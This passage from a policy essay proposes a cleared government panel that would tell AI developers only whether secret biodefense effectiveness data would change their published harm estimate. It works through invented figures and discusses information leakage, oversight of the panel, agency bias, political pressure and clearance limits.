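A panel could be useful without disclosing d. Suppose a developer publishes an estimate using the invented figures from earlier. Without AI or defenses, attacks would kill an average of 100 people a year, and the model triples successful attacks. The developer assumes that d is 0.5 whether or not attackers have the model, which makes marginal harm 100 deaths a year. It has promised to restrict the model if marginal harm is 80 or more deaths a year. Anyone can work out that the decision to restrict the model would change only if d is above 0.6.

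The panel reads the secret material and answers only whether the true value would move the estimate across that line, which applies the value-of-information test to a single fact. If the panel concludes that d is 0.3, marginal harm is 140 deaths a year. The developer's figure was much too low, but the panel still answers no because the developer was going to restrict the model anyway. If d is 0.75, marginal harm is 50 and the panel answers yes. Either way, the developer learns only whether d is above or below 0.6.

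The panel may well not know the true value of d. If its members think d could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, with an average of 0.55, they can use the average, because expected harm is proportional to 1 − d. Marginal harm is then 90 and the answer is no. But they should also be free to answer that they cannot tell. That answer would still be useful to a developer, who would learn that the government has no better figure to offer.

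The panel also has to see the developer's test results, because the model may weaken the defenses. If official files support a d of 0.7 but the model lowers it to 0.6, marginal harm is 90 deaths a year instead of 60, and the right answer changes from yes to no.

Even a correct answer from the panel covers only one term of the developer's estimate. If undefended attacks would really kill 1,000 people a year, the developer should restrict the model unless d is above 0.96. If they would kill only 10, marginal harm would stay below 80 whatever the value of d. The panel should therefore be able to object to the rest of the estimate, and it should state that its answer depends on the developer's other figures. Otherwise a company could present a narrow check on defenses as official approval of the whole calculation.

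Repeated questions would reveal the secret. Lowering the line from 80 deaths to 60 moves the critical value of d from 0.6 to 0.7, and lowering it to 40 moves it to 0.8. With well-chosen lines, each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers would determine d to within 0.01. Several developers could do the same by asking one question each and sharing the answers. The panel would need to fix the line before it sees an estimate, use the same line for similar models, and track how much its answers disclose in total.

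The panel would also have little time, because the June order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before release. If the panel began by asking DHS, HHS and city health departments for their test results, it would probably still be waiting when the month ended. It would have to collect and assess those results beforehand, then use the 30 days to judge whether the new model changes its assessment.

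Suitable members may already exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, should check the government's classified cyber standards. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal addresses cyber risk, and a biological version would need different centers and people who understand local health departments.

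### Objections to secret judgments

The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot verify the answer. Hickok complains that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and leaves companies little means of contesting a decision. She adds that some developers' own staff may not learn how their models scored because they lack clearances. An answer about biodefense that outsiders cannot check would have the same faults, and an official "no" might end a debate that ought to continue.

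People can check a panel's process without seeing the secret information it uses. The panel could publish its question, its method and its members' names. Officials could give the same files to two panels that do not confer, or include invented cases with known answers to test the members' reasoning. Government auditors with clearances, who already examine the stockpile's contents, could review the panel's records. These checks would catch mistakes like the wrong formula in the 2006 assessment, but they could not show that the panel's value for d was right, since no large attack has tested the defenses.

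Agencies also have a stake in the answer, since an official defending a program has a reason to report that it works well. DHS told auditors that BioWatch met its objective, but DHS had no analysis linking the best test results to that claim. In the example, if the true d is 0.5 and the department reports 0.65, estimated marginal harm falls from 100 to 70 deaths a year and the restriction no longer applies to the model. An agency asking for a larger budget has the opposite incentive, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

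A panel can partly protect itself by asking for raw test results and by including people from agencies that do not run the program in question. The federally funded centers would be less independent here than on cyber risk. They may not take developers' money, but they work for the government, and one of them, Sandia National Laboratories, led some of the modeling that DHS cited to defend BioWatch. A center should not review its own earlier work.

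Political pressure is a separate danger. ABC News reports that some critics of the testing center's new arrangement fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be true. Sending each answer to the developer and the responsible congressional committees at the same time would make it harder to change quietly, with almost no loss of secrecy.

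Clearance requirements also exclude people whose knowledge is needed. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and many researchers who understand AI or epidemics are not American. A small cleared group that advises on every model may also develop shared blind spots. If uncleared experts did all the work that needs no secrets, including the laboratory trials and the criticism of the published estimate, the cleared group would only have to answer the question about defenses. That would reduce the loss of expertise, but outside experts still could not tell whether the cleared group had misunderstood a detector result.

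Better American secrets can't make up for excluding other governments, because people around the world can use the same model and defenses differ from one country to another. If the panel found that d was 0.7 in the United States, that figure would not apply to an attack in Britain or India, where officials hold different drugs and plans. Estimates such as Righetti's cover deaths worldwide. Each country could ask its own panel the same question about the same published estimate without showing its files to anyone else, but its panel would need access to the model or to the developer's test results.
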